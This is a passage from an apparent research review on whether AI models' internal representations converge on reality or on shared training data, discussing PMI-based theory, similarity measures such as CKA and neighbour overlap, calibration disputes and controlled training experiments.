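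The big difference is that outsiders can inspect more of a climate model than of a language model. A climate model is built from stated physics, so a modeller can replace one formula for clouds, run the model again and see which results still hold. That is close to what Levins recommended. A language model has no separate formula for medicine or law to replace, and most leading developers keep their training data secret. Someone who polls models from five companies can't list which assumptions vary among them, so they can't tell how much of the relevant uncertainty those models cover. Climate science has a milder version of this problem, since many groups don't make their source code freely available.

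Language models are much easier to test than climate models, though. Climate scientists have one Earth and must wait decades to check a projection, whereas a researcher can give a panel of language models thousands of questions with known answers in an afternoon and count how often a unanimous answer is wrong. That error rate is a good guide to new questions of the same kind, but a weaker guide to questions that nobody can yet answer, for the same reason that a good fit to past temperature trends did not improve predictions of future ones.

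## The theoretical argument that capable models converge on reality

Climate modellers can't assume that what their models agree on is true, but Huh and colleagues offer a reason to expect this of neural networks. They argue that images and text are both records of one world, so networks that model either kind of record well should end up with the same representation. They call this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows on a wall and take them for real things. In this analogy, training data are the shadows, and larger and better models are supposed to recover more of the world that casts them.

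The paper also reports that representations become more similar as models improve, a finding that *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) partly disputes. The theoretical argument doesn't depend on those measurements. One part gives reasons for models to become alike, and the other derives what they would converge on.

### Three pressures towards one representation

The more tasks a network must perform, the fewer internal arrangements will work. A network that only has to distinguish dogs from cars can do so with many arrangements. Fewer will work if it must also name breeds, describe photographs and answer questions about wolves. Predicting the next word already involves many tasks, because different sentences call for grammar, geography or arithmetic.

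Model size also affects convergence. A small network can compute only a limited range of functions, which may not include the best representation, so two small networks may end up with different poor approximations. If a single best representation exists, larger networks are more likely to come close to it, and therefore to one another.

But a larger network can also fit the same data in more ways, which could make models less alike. Huh and colleagues answer that training tends to produce simple solutions, and that this tendency is stronger in larger networks. Part of the tendency comes from deliberate measures such as weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights during training, but part appears without any such measure.

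Training on a bigger sample only brings a model closer to the population the sample came from, which for a language model is mostly what people have written. This weakens the argument from tasks, in which Huh and colleagues reason that a model trained on more data gets better at capturing reality, meaning the process that generated the data. To predict the next word well on a page promoting a false cure, a language model has to predict the false claims. More text narrows the range of representations that work, whether or not the text is accurate.

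Tasks also don't fully determine a network's representations. As Braun and colleagues showed with their elephant, a network can rearrange its representations without changing any output, so something else has to select among the arrangements. In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) identify one candidate, stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples. They studied networks that multiply their input by several matrices in turn. Stochastic gradient descent brings every layer of two such networks to the same representation, up to rotation and scale, even when the networks differ in depth and width and each receives its own transformed version of the inputs.

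Almost none of the equally accurate solutions match in this way. The randomness of the batches slightly penalises solutions where individual examples still produce large weight updates, and the matching solutions minimise this penalty. None of the three pressures explains the match, because the networks have one task, extra capacity plays no part, and all the solutions compute the same function, so none is a simpler fit to the data than another.

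Weight decay, which Huh and colleagues list as a source of simplicity, destroys this match when the two networks receive differently transformed inputs. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) proved in *From Plato to Aristotle* that when two runs of a simple linear network use the same data, weight decay instead makes them agree on all distances between inputs. Without weight decay, and with idealised smooth training, different starting weights lead to differences in the representations that no amount of data removes. Real networks are far more complicated, but these results show that a training method can create or destroy similarity while the world stays the same.

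Simplicity would lead models to the truth only if the truth were simpler than the available errors. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small language models on 5,000 mathematics problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The test compared the probability a model gave to the correct solution with the total it gave to all the wrong solutions the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution half of the combined probability.

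When the errors were random, the correct solution's share was 59% in a model with 86 million weights, while three smaller models showed no preference for it. When a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem, no model favored the correct solution. Its share ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%, below half mainly because the false solutions were slightly shorter. However, with a different kind of false rule, the largest model favored the correct solution, with a share of 55.6%.

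Training therefore removed some scattered errors but mostly left systematic ones in place, and systematic errors are the ones that several models are likely to share. But Krestnikov's models were far smaller than today's leading ones and had no other evidence against the false rules, such as results from a calculator.

### From events to similarity scores

The second part of the argument is a proof about an idealised world made up of a sequence of separate events, $z_1, \dots, z_T$, drawn from an unknown probability distribution. An observation turns each event into a record, such as an image or a word. Huh and colleagues assume that observation is deterministic and one-to-one, so the same event always gives the same record and different events give different records.

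Suppose that a camera and a written log both record a street. In 2% of moments rain starts, in another 2% someone opens an umbrella, and in 10% someone sunbathes. If rain and umbrellas were unrelated, a randomly chosen pair of nearby moments would show rain first and an umbrella second with probability $0.02 \times 0.02$, or 0.04%. Suppose the real figure is 0.8%, which is 20 times as high. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of that ratio:

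$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

The PMI of rain and umbrellas is $\log 20$, or about 3.0. If rain and sunbathing occur together a tenth as often as unrelated events would, their PMI is $\log 0.1$, or about −2.3. Unrelated events have a PMI of zero.

Now take a contrastive learner, a network trained to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. If half the training pairs are of each kind, a pair showing rain and an umbrella is 20 times as likely to be a real one, so the correct log odds are $\log 20$, which is exactly the PMI. The network represents each observation $x$ as a vector $f(x)$, and its score for a pair is the inner product of the two vectors. With enough data and successful training, the scores become

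$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b) \rangle = \text{PMI}(x_a, x_b) + c$$

where $c$ is the same for every pair. Vectors with exactly these inner products exist only if the PMI table meets a mathematical condition. Huh and colleagues prove that a sufficiently "smooth" world meets it, and suggest that the requirement could be relaxed.

Because each event has exactly one image and one word, the word for rain occurs near the word for umbrella as often as the image of rain occurs near the image of an umbrella. The PMI of the pair is 3.0 in both records. A network trained only on the images and one trained only on the log therefore learn the same table of inner products, apart from the constant. If the constants are equal too, one network's vectors are a rotation or reflection of the other's. Neither network was trained on the other's data, so in this world their agreement comes from the events.

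Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colours. They counted how often pairs of colours appeared within four pixels of each other in a large set of small photographs, then arranged the colours so that pairs with high PMI were close together. The result roughly matched both the arrangement of colours in two language models and a standard map of how people perceive colour differences. This is good evidence that different kinds of data can lead to the same structure. However, human vision influences both sources, because engineers design cameras to suit human eyes and people invented the colour words.

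### Where the proof stops applying

The strongest assumption is that observation is one-to-one, meaning that different events always produce different records. If the log's writer puts "bad weather" for both rain and umbrellas, a model can't learn to tell them apart from the log. Huh and colleagues say their proof strictly holds only when each record preserves all the information in the underlying events. They doubt that language can convey the experience of a total solar eclipse, or that an image can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest a weaker version, in which two models can align only as far as their inputs carry the same information.

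Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, object that much writing doesn't record observations. Their example is the word for "dragon", which in both English and Portuguese sits close to the words for "serpent" and "monster". Pictures of dragons also resemble pictures of serpents and monsters. Since dragons don't exist, these representations must match because of what people write and draw.

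Even with perfect observation, the learner recovers only how often pairs of things occur together. The PMI of rain and umbrellas is the same in either order, so the table doesn't show which causes the other. It also doesn't show which statements are true. "Sydney" and "capital of Australia" often appear together, partly because people mistake Sydney for the capital and partly because others correct them, and both kinds of sentence raise the PMI.

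The proof also covers only one family of training methods, contrastive learning. Most language models learn by predicting the next token, and Huh and colleagues cite other work for the claim that such models learn similar relations. Shi and colleagues show that the choice of method matters even among contrastive learners. In their idealised model, two learners with different training objectives rank all distances in the same order, so each item has the same nearest neighbours in both, but the sizes of those distances differ. For one setting of the model, if one learner puts two pairs of items at squared distances of 1 and 2, the other puts them at about 1.26 and 1.73.

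Huh and colleagues also name causes of convergence that have nothing to do with the structure of the world. Researchers often try to build systems that reason like people, which could make models' representations human-like even if other forms of intelligence are possible. A design can also succeed partly because it suits the available chips, an effect known as the "hardware lottery". Usama and Chang likewise attribute the similarity they measured to the statistics of language and the transformer design. The argument for convergence also applies only to models that must do many things well, so a system that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common.

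They expect larger models to make fewer false statements, provided that the training data are diverse and preserve enough information about the world. They also expect larger models to exaggerate the biases in their data less, and so to reflect those biases more accurately. If several developers use data with the same bias, their models should therefore agree more closely on a biased answer as they get larger.

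### How a "true" direction can mean the majority view

Some evidence seems to show that models represent truth itself. In many language models, a flat boundary separates the representations of true statements from those of false ones, and the same boundary works across many subjects. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows how such a boundary can arise from the statistics of text alone.

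The researchers start from the idea that false statements tend to appear together. After a claim that the moon landing was a hoax, a model can predict the next sentence better if it assigns more probability to another false claim. In a collection of news articles, they found that events marked as definitely not having happened occurred together in the same article about twice as often as they would by chance. This is an imperfect measure of falsehood, since an article can truthfully report that something didn't happen.

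The researchers then trained a one-layer network on short sequences, each pairing two subjects with answers, such as the capital of France with Paris and Churchill's nationality with British. In 99% of the sequences both answers were the regular ones, and in the rest both were random. The network memorised the regular answers within about 1,000 training steps. A boundary between its representations of regular and random sequences appeared only after about 7,500 steps. At about the same time, the network became less confident in the regular second answer when the first was wrong.

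False context also affected a real model, Meta's Llama 3 8B, which assigned the correct ending of a statement less than a quarter as much probability after two false sentences as after two true ones.

In this experiment, the "true" answer is the one that usually follows a subject. If the researchers had paired France with Rome in 99% of the sequences, the same training would have put Rome on the "true" side of the boundary. Ravfogel and colleagues similarly describe the notion of truth in large language models as consistency with most of the training examples. Two models whose boundaries match may therefore have learned only which claims are most common in text. On well-documented subjects the most common claim is usually correct, so a test of familiar facts can't distinguish truth from the majority view.

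The experiment shows one way such a boundary can form, and there may be others. Real text contains logical connections that the short sequences lack. For example, if a town is in a certain county and that county is in a certain country, the town must be in that country too. A model that uses such connections might reject a common claim because it conflicts with many others.

### The disjunction problem

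Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that even if two models arrive at the same representation, their similarity can't settle what the representation is about. They draw on the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. Suppose a certain brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, but a horse in poor light sometimes triggers it too. If a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents "dog, or horse in poor light", and the person who takes the horse for a dog has made no mistake. A theory of representation has to explain why taking the horse for a dog is a mistake.

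A language model may have an internal state that occurs whenever it processes text about a certain disease. That state could represent the disease or what people write about the disease. The two appear together in nearly all training text, so both readings fit the same table of similarities, and finding the same table in a second model doesn't help to choose between them. The two readings differ in cases like bixonimania, an invented eye condition, where the text exists but the disease doesn't.

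Landau and Keren suggest studying what a state does within the model. On one influential view, what a state represents depends on its function in guiding successful behaviour. The philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that learning can establish such a function without biological evolution. By that standard, there would be more reason to say that a model represents diseases if it were rewarded for diagnoses that laboratory tests later confirm than if it were trained only to continue medical text.

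The disjunction problem also arises for human minds, so it can't show that models fail to represent the world. It does leave room for a more modest reading of the hypothesis, which Landau and Keren also describe. On this reading, models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations, but it leaves open what that source is. *Reality and Practice* argues that the mathematics supports no more than this, because the proof ends with a co-occurrence statistic of the data. It proposes instead that models converge on how people currently use words and images, which can change. Huh and colleagues themselves allow that an "event" may be just a label that links observations, with no further physical meaning.

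Ramidi and Scharp distinguish three claims: that models' representations share a structure, that this structure is accurate, and that it captures the fundamental nature of reality. They accept that the structure is shared, deny that it is fundamental, and take no position on whether it is accurate. Accuracy is the claim that matters to someone deciding whether to trust an answer that several models share, because a model can be right about a drug interaction without capturing the fundamental nature of reality.

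### Predictions that separate the two explanations

Much of the evidence that models converge on reality fits equally well with the view that they become similar because they share training data. Under either explanation, representations should become more similar as models improve, because better models capture more of the patterns in their data. Both explanations also fit a finding by Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, that models' representations are more alike for common words than for rare ones. More examples reduce random error whether or not the examples are accurate.

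The accounts make different predictions for models that have no training data in common. If the world drives convergence, these models should still develop similar representations wherever their data record the same facts, but if shared text drives it, models should become less similar as their training data overlap less. Comparing image models with language models is only a partial test, because people choose both what to photograph and what to write about. Ramidi and Scharp raise the possibility that the shared structure reflects human biology, culture and life on Earth. Instrument readings that nobody selected for their human interest would make a cleaner test.

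The convergence and shared-data explanations also make different predictions when most of the shared text is wrong but other evidence points to the right answer. If models are converging on reality, more capable models should give the right answer more often, even though most documents contradict it. If models agree because they share data, more capable models should repeat the common error at least as reliably as weaker ones. The test is fair only if the contrary evidence is available to the models, because Huh and colleagues' argument gives no reason to expect a model to correct an error that all its data support.

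Wrong answers also test the argument, because convergence on reality explains why capable models give the same right answers but not why they would make the same mistakes. If models' wrong answers match more often as capability rises, some shared artifact is probably contributing. Researchers checking this have to control for question difficulty, because better models miss mainly the harder questions, and some of those have one wrong option that would attract almost anyone.

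## Measurements of similarity between models' internal representations

Researchers with access to models' internal vectors can test whether capable models converge. They give two models the same inputs and score how similarly the two sets of vectors are arranged. Several groups have done this with largely the same open models and reached different conclusions, mainly because they defined "similar" differently.

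### Two measures

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap compares which inputs two models place close together. For each input $i$, let $N_A(i)$ be the $k$ inputs closest to it in model A, and $N_B(i)$ the $k$ closest in model B. With $n$ inputs, the score is the average share of neighbours that the models have in common:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

If the two nearest neighbours of "wolf" are "dog" and "fox" in model A, and "dog" and "sheep" in model B, "wolf" contributes 0.5. A score of 1 means that every input has the same nearest neighbours in both models, though the distances to them may differ.

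Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses the full table of inner products between inputs. Researchers first shift each model's vectors so that they average zero, which gives the centered tables $\bar K_A$ and $\bar K_B$, and then compare the tables entry by entry:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_A(i,j)\,\bar K_B(i,j)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_A(i,j)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_B(i,j)^2}}$$

CKA is 1 if one table is a positive multiple of the other, so rotating a model's vectors or scaling them all equally doesn't change the score.

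The two measures can give opposite verdicts. Suppose that each model represents a word by a single number:

| | wolf | dog | cat | cup | jug | teapot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9 | 10 | 12 | −9 | −10 | −12 |
| Model B | 9 | 12 | 10 | −9 | −12 | −10 |

With one number per word, CKA is the squared correlation between the rows, which is $(642/650)^2$, or about 0.98. It is this high because both models put the animals far from the crockery. But the neighbour overlap with $k=1$ is zero, because all six words have a different nearest neighbour in each model. The word nearest to "wolf", for example, is "dog" in model A and "cat" in model B.

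Two models can also have the same nearest neighbours but low CKA. Suppose that in model A, wolf and dog are at 11 and 9, cup and teapot at 1 and −1, and car and bus at −9 and −11. If the animals and the crockery swap positions in model B, every word keeps its nearest neighbour, so the overlap is 1, but CKA is only 0.26.

### The evidence from 2024

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places. They rated each model by how many of 19 classification tasks it solved, counting a task as solved if the model reached 80% of the best model's score. Models that solved more tasks had more neighbours in common. But the most able models may also have had more similar designs and data, because the collection mixed 17 vision transformers with 61 networks of an older design, some of them trained on synthetic images.

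They then compared vision models, given only 1,024 Wikipedia images, with language models, given only the captions. If both capture the same structure, two images that are neighbours in one model should have captions that are neighbours in the other. The overlap between the nearest neighbours in the two models ($k=10$) rose steadily as the language models got better at predicting text. Language models that aligned better with DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions, also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

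Even so, the overlap reached only 0.16, so fewer than two neighbours in ten matched. Random pairing would give about 0.01, so the models clearly share something. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference. Some of it comes from what captions leave out, since more detailed captions raised the overlap.

They first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend. They preferred neighbour overlap because CKA also depends on how a model relates things that have nothing to do with each other, such as an orange and Bill Gates. That is a sensible reason, but their main evidence is therefore about neighbours, while their hypothesis is about the whole representation.

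### Translation without paired examples

If two models arrange texts in the same shape, it should be possible to translate one model's vectors into the other's without knowing which vectors represent the same text. Huh and colleagues suggested that convergence might make this possible, and Jha and colleagues (2025) did it for text embeddings, the vectors that models produce for whole pieces of text.

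The method relies on cycle consistency, meaning that a vector translated into the other model's space and back should match the original. A reversible scrambling would pass this test too, so the translated vectors must also be spread out in the same way as the second model's own vectors. The task resembles lining up two unlabeled maps by their coastlines, which is possible only if the coastlines match.

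*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) includes this work among results that people often take as evidence of convergence. It argues that such results come from restricted settings and don't extend to real collections of images and text. This objection is weaker for translation between two text models. But both models learned from text, so their representations could have a similar shape because of the world itself or because of what people write about it.

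### Chance similarity and calibration

Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can get higher similarity scores even when their representations are unrelated. One cause is width, the number of values in each vector. Random vectors with many values are nearly at right angles to one another, so each input's vector is similar only to itself. This happens in both models, so their tables of similarities between inputs look alike whatever the inputs are.

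Shi and colleagues give the exact size of this effect. If researchers pair the inputs at random, the average CKA is

$$\frac{\sqrt{r_A\,r_B}}{n-1}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the models' effective dimensions, roughly the number of directions in which their vectors vary substantially. With 1,024 inputs, two models with an effective dimension of 20 would score about 0.02 by chance, and two with an effective dimension of 200 would score about 0.20. The chance level of neighbour overlap is $k/(n-1)$, which doesn't depend on width.

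Depth also inflates similarity scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 30 layers each give 900 comparisons, and the highest of 900 chance scores will be well above the average.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by null calibration. They shuffle the captions so that each image has a random one, compute the score again, and repeat this many times. The score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed becomes the threshold $\tau$, and the calibrated score is

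$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes 0.17. When the reported score is the best match over all layers, the search for the best match is repeated in each shuffle, so that the threshold also accounts for high scores found by chance when searching many layers.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models from the families that Huh and colleagues had used. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The models' representations also shared neighbours, but the distances between those neighbours did not match. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a narrower claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

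### Larger collections and stricter tests

Koepke and colleagues questioned whether those neighbourhoods are local. In a collection of 1,024 images, an image's ten nearest neighbours make up about 1% of the collection, and some have little to do with the original image. Two models may then share a neighbour only because the collection contains nothing closer. In a larger collection, a vision model might match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches the photograph's caption with another that names the same make of car.

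They kept the same 1,024 test items but drew the neighbours from ever larger collections. For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the overlap with $k=10$ fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the collection grew to 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so a larger collection doesn't by itself make high overlap impossible. When they set $k$ to 1% of the collection, the overlap between vision and language models held steady as the collection grew. They concluded that the two kinds of model share broad categories but not fine detail.

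Short captions can't fully explain why vision and language models agree less than two vision models do. Koepke and colleagues wrote captions of different lengths for a standard set of photographs, and agreement between vision and language models stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. On a measure that compares the ranking of all distances, it levelled off at 51 to 58% of the agreement between two vision models. Six language models given the same captions ordered images within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Language models are thus far more like one another than like models that learned from pictures. Shared text would produce that pattern, but so would differences between what pictures and captions record.

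The link between alignment and ability also weakened in newer models. In a set of 55 language models, higher scores on reasoning tests no longer came with closer alignment to DINOv2 among those that outperformed the best model in the 2024 study.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argued that Gröger and colleagues had changed two things at once by comparing neighbour overlap, which is local and ignores distances, with CKA, which is global and depends on them. To separate these differences, they built a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, they found the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the inputs with the smallest total length, and then counted the links that two models' trees shared. After calibration, this score rose with model ability much as neighbour overlap did.

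You et al. then gave less credit to a shared link if its length differed between the models. Under a mild version of this rule, a link whose length differed by 10% kept about 91% of its credit, and the average scores kept 83 to 86% of their original value. Under a stricter version, the same link kept 39% of its credit, and the scores kept 35 to 39% of their original value. A stricter rule inevitably lowers the scores, so the more informative result is that they also rose less with the models' ability. You et al. concluded that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

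### Do the studies conflict?

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues argued that these groups had applied tests of different strength. If two models agree on all distances, they must also agree on the order of those distances, and therefore on every neighbour and every spanning tree. None of these implications holds in reverse. Huh and colleagues' hypothesis requires agreement on distances, the strongest of these tests, but their evidence came from one of the weakest.

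Shi and colleagues also found that much of the spanning-tree result repeats the neighbour result. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and such links made up about 88% of those that vision and language models shared. The models also shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but the researchers couldn't establish that the number of these shared links grows with model size.

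They confirmed that neighbour overlap between vision and language models falls as the collection grows, and attributed this at least partly to scale. With $k$ fixed, a larger collection tests finer distinctions, which explains the collapse. But the collapse is still a problem for the hypothesis because, as Koepke and colleagues point out, identical representations would have the same neighbours at every scale. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, overlap between copies of one language model trained from different random starting weights barely changed as the collection grew.

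Their most damaging finding is that calibration can subtract too much from the larger models' scores. The threshold for a best match over all layers tends to follow the layer with the highest chance level, even when the best match is in another layer, so the correction can be too large if that chance level grows quickly with model size. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correlation between CKA and model size went from 0.68 before calibration to −0.85 after it. In a fourth family, Pythia, the trend kept its direction after calibration. When the researchers compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the trend kept its direction in all four families.

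Global convergence therefore remains possible, but that is not evidence that it happens. Two of the families had only three sizes each, too few to establish a trend. The results also depended on how the data were prepared. In the BLOOMZ family at middle depth, the trend reversed depending on whether extreme values were trimmed, so it is weak support for any hypothesis about the world. With trimming, which is Huh and colleagues' method, the correlations with size were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. Without it, they were −1.00 and −0.92.

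Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that more data alone won't settle whether models' representations converge, because the answer depends on which differences between them count. If two representations count as the same whenever a reversible linear change turns one into the other, almost any two models will match when the vectors have at least as many values as there are inputs. Models of different widths and training will generally not match if all distances must be equal.

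### Similarity on problems that models get wrong

None of those scores separates correct answers from wrong ones, but Usama and Chang did so using 16 open language models and 800 problems, 200 each in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They sorted the problems by how many of the 14 smaller models, which had 1.5 to 14 billion weights, answered them correctly. They used the other two models, with 70 and 72 billion weights, to check the effect of size.

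The average CKA between models was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved. Adding the two large models changed these averages to 0.901 and 0.839. The difference was wider among four models without post-training, whose average was 0.962 on problems that none of them solved and 0.827 on problems that all of them solved. If representations converged because models get the world right, one would expect them to be more similar on the problems that more models solved.

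The pattern depended on the subject:

| Subject | CKA on hard problems minus CKA on easy ones |
|---|---|
| Science | +0.110 |
| Popular misconceptions | +0.084 |
| Common sense | +0.007 |
| Mathematics | −0.122 |

The difference for common sense is negligible, and in mathematics the models were more alike on problems they solved (0.89) than on those they didn't (0.76). Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways, whereas a science question can be answered in several ways. They thought of this explanation after seeing the result, but it fits the idea that the world constrains good answers, at least where it also constrains the method.

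For the other subjects, they suggest that a model's attention spreads more evenly over the text of a hard problem, which makes the model's vector for that problem less distinctive. In the six models they checked, attention did tend to be more evenly spread on problems that fewer models solved. The correlations were moderate, and they don't show that the spread of attention caused the similarity.

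Untrained networks were more alike than trained ones, with an average CKA of 0.864 over all 800 problems, against 0.612 after training. Untrained networks probably group problems by surface features such as length and wording, and training replaces some of that grouping with distinctions that vary between models. This is consistent with the 2024 trend, because training could first make models less alike and further improvement could then bring them closer.

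### Does inflation explain these figures?

Usama and Chang didn't calibrate their CKA scores against shuffled pairs, and tests like theirs inflate CKA because the models' vectors have far more values (roughly 1,500 to 5,000) than there are problems in each group. The scores of 0.897 and 0.830 therefore can't be read as levels of agreement.

The difference between the scores for hard and easy problems is more reliable, because the same models, with the same widths and depths, produced both. The hard group is slightly smaller, which raises its chance level by about 11% if the effective dimension is the same. If chance were 0.20 for the easy problems, it would be 0.22 for the hard ones. That increase is too small to explain the whole difference of 0.067. However, the effective dimension may differ between the two groups, and the scores alone aren't enough to rule that out.

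Neighbour overlap is a better check, because its chance level depends only on $k$ and the number of problems. With $k=5$, Usama and Chang found an overlap of 0.645 on hard problems and 0.584 on easy ones. Chance would give 0.025 and 0.022, so it can't explain the difference. Overlap was also higher between untrained networks (0.592) than between trained ones (0.435), with a chance level below 0.01 for both. The known inflation of CKA therefore can't account for either result. The cause of the difference between hard and easy problems remains uncertain, since the two groups also contain different mixtures of subjects, and the effect nearly vanishes in one subject and reverses in another.

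### From similar representations to true answers

Similarity between models' internal representations is some evidence about their general abilities. Vision and language models share more nearest neighbours in their representations than expected by chance, so they have learned some of the same broad categories from different kinds of data. Among the language models of 2024, those with more of this shared structure also did better on several tasks.

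Similarity between models' internal representations tells us little about whether a particular answer is right. Usama and Chang measured an average similarity (CKA) of 0.959 when both models in a pair were wrong, compared with 0.897 when both were right. Taking high similarity as a sign of truth would therefore have been misleading on these problems.

They also looked directly for shared information about correctness. They trained a simple classifier to predict from one model's vectors whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to another model. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing this information from the models' vectors changed only 1.5% of answers in a test limited to the five problems that every model had solved, and 5.5% in a broader test. The models therefore shared a faint signal of correctness that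 had little effect on their answers.

The similarity was mostly in the earlier layers. The average CKA between models was 0.875 up to the layer where a classifier could first predict whether a model would be right, and 0.274 after it. Part of the drop may come from the models' different tokenizers, because the last layers prepare the next token. But the result suggests that models process a question similarly and then produce their answers differently, so similar representations of a question are poor evidence that two models have reasoned alike.

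Even a perfect match between models' internal representations wouldn't show that their answer is true, because models trained on the same fake reports could all represent bixonimania, an invented eye condition, as similar to real ones.

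## Experiments that separate shared data from the structure of the world

Comparing finished models can't show why they are alike, because their developers varied the data, the design and the training method at once. Researchers who train models from scratch can change one of these and keep the others fixed.

An ideal experiment would have two parts. In the first, researchers would train models on separate data about the same world, such as Chinese textbooks for one model and Portuguese textbooks for another, with no common sources. In the second, they would train several models on the same text, which would describe an altered world but still contain some evidence that points to the truth.

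If the models still agree in the first part, that would suggest the world causes their agreement, while agreement on the alteration in the second part would suggest that shared data does.

Researchers have tried both parts on a small scale. The first part may be impossible at full scale. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) concedes that today's large models can't have completely independent training data.

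### Separate photographs of faces

The closest match to the first part uses diffusion models, which are networks trained to recover photographs after random noise has been added to them. A trained network can then turn pure noise, step by step, into a new picture.

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of these networks on non-overlapping sets of celebrity photographs, then gave both networks the same noise. Networks trained on up to 100 photographs each reproduced pictures from their own sets. With 100,000 photographs each, the two networks produced nearly identical faces that did not resemble the pictures in either set.

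This refutes the simplest shared-data explanation, that models agree because they saw the same examples. But both sets came from one collection, so they share its biases. If celebrities smile in most of the photographs, both networks will learn that people usually smile. Two language models trained on different halves of the web would have the same problem.

The source can be another model instead of the physical world. In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2023), researchers trained one diffusion model on images that another had generated. Given the same noise, the two models tended to produce the same picture, with a reproducibility score of 0.80.

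A network's design also affects what it learns. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained a network to remove noise from pictures of plain disks, which varied in only five ways: horizontal position, vertical position, size, and the brightness of the disk and of the background. An ideal network would preserve those five kinds of variation and remove everything else. The trained network also preserved wave-like patterns along the disk's edge and across the background, so some noise remained. Two networks of this design would probably make the same error, even if they were trained on separate data.

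The agreement on faces has limits too. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) found that networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 faces give different results when the input contains only a little noise. The networks seem to share the broad structure of a face but not the fine detail.

Text in different languages provides nearly separate data. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) cites 2018 work by Lample and colleagues in which a rotation or reflection could line up the word vectors of one language with those of another. Shared sentences can't easily explain that match. But newspapers and encyclopedias in different languages cover the same events and often translate one another, so the common structure could still come from what people choose to write about.

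### Varying how much two models share

In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained models in pairs. The two training sets in each pair had the same size and covered the same categories, but they shared anywhere from none to all of their examples. The experiments used ResNet18 (an image classifier), a variational autoencoder (which compresses and reconstructs images) and nanoGPT (a small language model).

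In nearly every setting, similarity between representations (measured by CKA) rose with the overlap, even on test inputs unlike the training data. The exceptions were among the autoencoders, which may have been too small to learn rich representations.

In another experiment, the researchers kept the images identical and changed the task. Each image contained a coloured shape and a digit. In the pairs with the least overlap, one network identified the shape and the other the digit. In the middle group, each network identified two features, one of which both had to learn. In the last group, both identified the shape, the digit and the colour. CKA again rose as the tasks overlapped more, which supports the argument by Huh and colleagues that common tasks make models alike. However, the number of categories each network had to distinguish also rose, from 8 or 10 to 800. The networks may have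 become more alike because each was learning more, rather than because their tasks overlapped.

Li and colleagues compared these effects using mutual information, which measures how much the degree of overlap reveals about the CKA score. It was 0.360 for data overlap, 0.566 for task overlap, and 0.747 when both increased together. These figures measure how closely similarity tracks overlap, not how much it rises. The experiments also used different images, so the figures don't show that tasks matter more than data.

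When both increased together, the trend reversed for familiar images in two image collections, and networks with fewer categories in common were more alike. The researchers attribute this to a wider spread of vectors in networks that learned more varied categories, but that explanation is doubtful because stretching all the vectors by the same factor does not change CKA.

Similarity rose with the share of common examples, which is consistent with the shared-data explanation. If it had not risen, that would have been evidence against this explanation. The experiment couldn't refute the explanation based on the structure of the world, since even the pairs with no examples in common drew on the same collection. Li and colleagues warn that similar representations could lead many models to make the same errors, but they didn't measure whether their own models did.

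### Identical data, different random seeds

If shared data were enough to produce agreement, models trained on identical data would agree completely. Researchers can test this by comparing models that differ only in their random seed, the number that sets chance elements of training such as the starting weights.

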